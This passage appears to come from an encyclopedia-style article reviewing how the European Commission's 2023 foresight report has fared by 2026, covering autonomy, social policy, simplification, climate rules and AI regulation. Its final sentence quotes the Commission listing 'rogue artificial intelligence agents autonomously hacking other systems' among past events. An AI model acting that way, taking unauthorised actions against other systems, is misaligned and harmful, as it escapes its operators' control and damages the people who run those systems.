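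Of the 2023 report's three themes, strategic autonomy has fared best. The European Commission's *Commission work programme 2027*, published on 4 November 2026, makes "independence" the priority for Europe's economy and includes a plan for a European corporation to secure critical raw materials. The 2023 report tied autonomy to sustainability and wellbeing, but the Commission now treats it more separately and links it mainly to defence and industrial strength.

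The social side has received less attention. According to *The policy priorities of the von der Leyen II Commission* (2026), a study by the European Parliament's research service (EPRS), the new Commission had announced over 400 initiatives by the end of August 2026. Almost half concerned prosperity and competitiveness, one in seven defence and security, and one in ten social fairness. These counts give a minor strategy the same weight as a major law, so they show where the Commission was active more than what it achieved. AK Europa noted that the 2026 programme, unlike the one for 2025, included plans for legislation for a more social Europe. For 2027 the Commission plans to hold a summit to "restate the commitment" to the EU's existing social principles, ten years after their adoption, which is some way short of a new social contract.

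Work on private investment has also moved slowly. In the report, the Commission called for "decisive progress" on the banking union and a single market for capital. One proposal still pending in 2023, for a common European scheme to insure bank deposits, dated from 2015. In its 2027 programme, the Commission still promises proposals to complete what it now calls the Savings and Investments Union.

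Simplification has become the Commission's main method. The Commission made it the "central goal" for 2026, to pursue partly through evaluations that "stress-test" existing EU laws. These evaluations look for ways to make a law simpler or cheaper, unlike the stress tests in foresight. The Commission has bundled many of the changes into "omnibus" packages, each of which amends several laws at once. It had proposed six when it presented the 2026 programme. According to the news site EUbusiness, these and other measures would save over EUR 8.6 billion. A year later the Commission had 12 packages, and it put the possible savings in administrative costs at EUR 22.3 billion a year.

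The conflict with the report is most direct in sustainability reporting. The change began under the previous Commission, which proposed in October 2023 to delay sector-specific disclosure standards by two years. The new Commission went much further in its first omnibus package, in February 2025, when it proposed to exempt about 80% of the companies covered by the reporting law. The report relies on private investors to pay for most of the transition, and they need to know which companies are polluting and which are changing. But the report also recommends cutting red tape, and large companies, which would still have to report, account for much of the pollution. The Commission can therefore claim to be following the recommendation on red tape, although its proposal weakens the basis for the one on private investment.

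In the report, the Commission called for green taxes and an end to environmentally harmful subsidies, so that prices would encourage people and firms to pollute less. Its main proposal for taxing energy this way dated from July 2021 and was still pending in 2023. The Commission now plans to withdraw it, according to Daily Baltic's *Commission scales back 2027 legislative plans* (2026). EU tax laws need the agreement of every Member State, and the governments had been deadlocked for five years. They are mostly responsible for the failure, but the Commission loses an instrument it had counted on.

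The climate goals have survived, though the rules for reaching them have held up less well. The 2040 target is now law, and *Europe's choices for the decade ahead* (2026), by the European Scientific Advisory Board on Climate Change, urges policymakers to cut emissions and adapt to climate change together. In the 2027 programme the Commission promises to "stay the course" on its targets and to consider a new scheme to promote heat pumps. But it also supports postponing some obligations under the EU's methane regulation, which in 2023 it had wanted Parliament and the Council to agree quickly.

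### Foresight after 2023

The Commission calls its foresight reports annual, but it published none in 2024, the year of the European elections and the change of Commission. The next report, *Resilience 2.0*, came out in 2025. At the start of December 2026, the Commission still listed no report for that year.

Foresight has also lost some political rank. In February 2024 the European Economic and Social Committee argued that the next Commission should keep a vice-president for foresight, who had made it easier for civil society to be heard, according to EU Reporter's *The European Economic and Social Committee calls for the role of Foresight*. Von der Leyen instead gave the task to the Commissioner for Intergenerational Fairness, who is not a vice-president, though the title does include an idea that the 2023 report wanted at the heart of policymaking.

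None of the six challenges in the 2023 report is specifically about technology, but in its 2025 report the Commission made "balancing the approach to technology" a separate challenge, alongside competitiveness, wellbeing and democracy.

The work programmes have changed more in how they treat AI. In October 2023 the Commission focused mainly on regulating it. Its proposals for the AI Act and for a directive to help people claim compensation for harm from AI systems were pending, and it warned that the time to guide the technology responsibly was running out. The AI Act became law in 2024, but the Commission announced in its 2025 programme that it would withdraw the directive. For 2027 it plans a blueprint for using AI in health, transport, farming and food, advanced manufacturing, and defence and space, along with investment in chips, data and computing power. The Commission also describes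 the risks more concretely, and in the 2027 programme's opening lines it lists "rogue artificial intelligence agents autonomously hacking other systems" among the past events that Europe must respond to, alongside Russian attacks, drought and wildfires.
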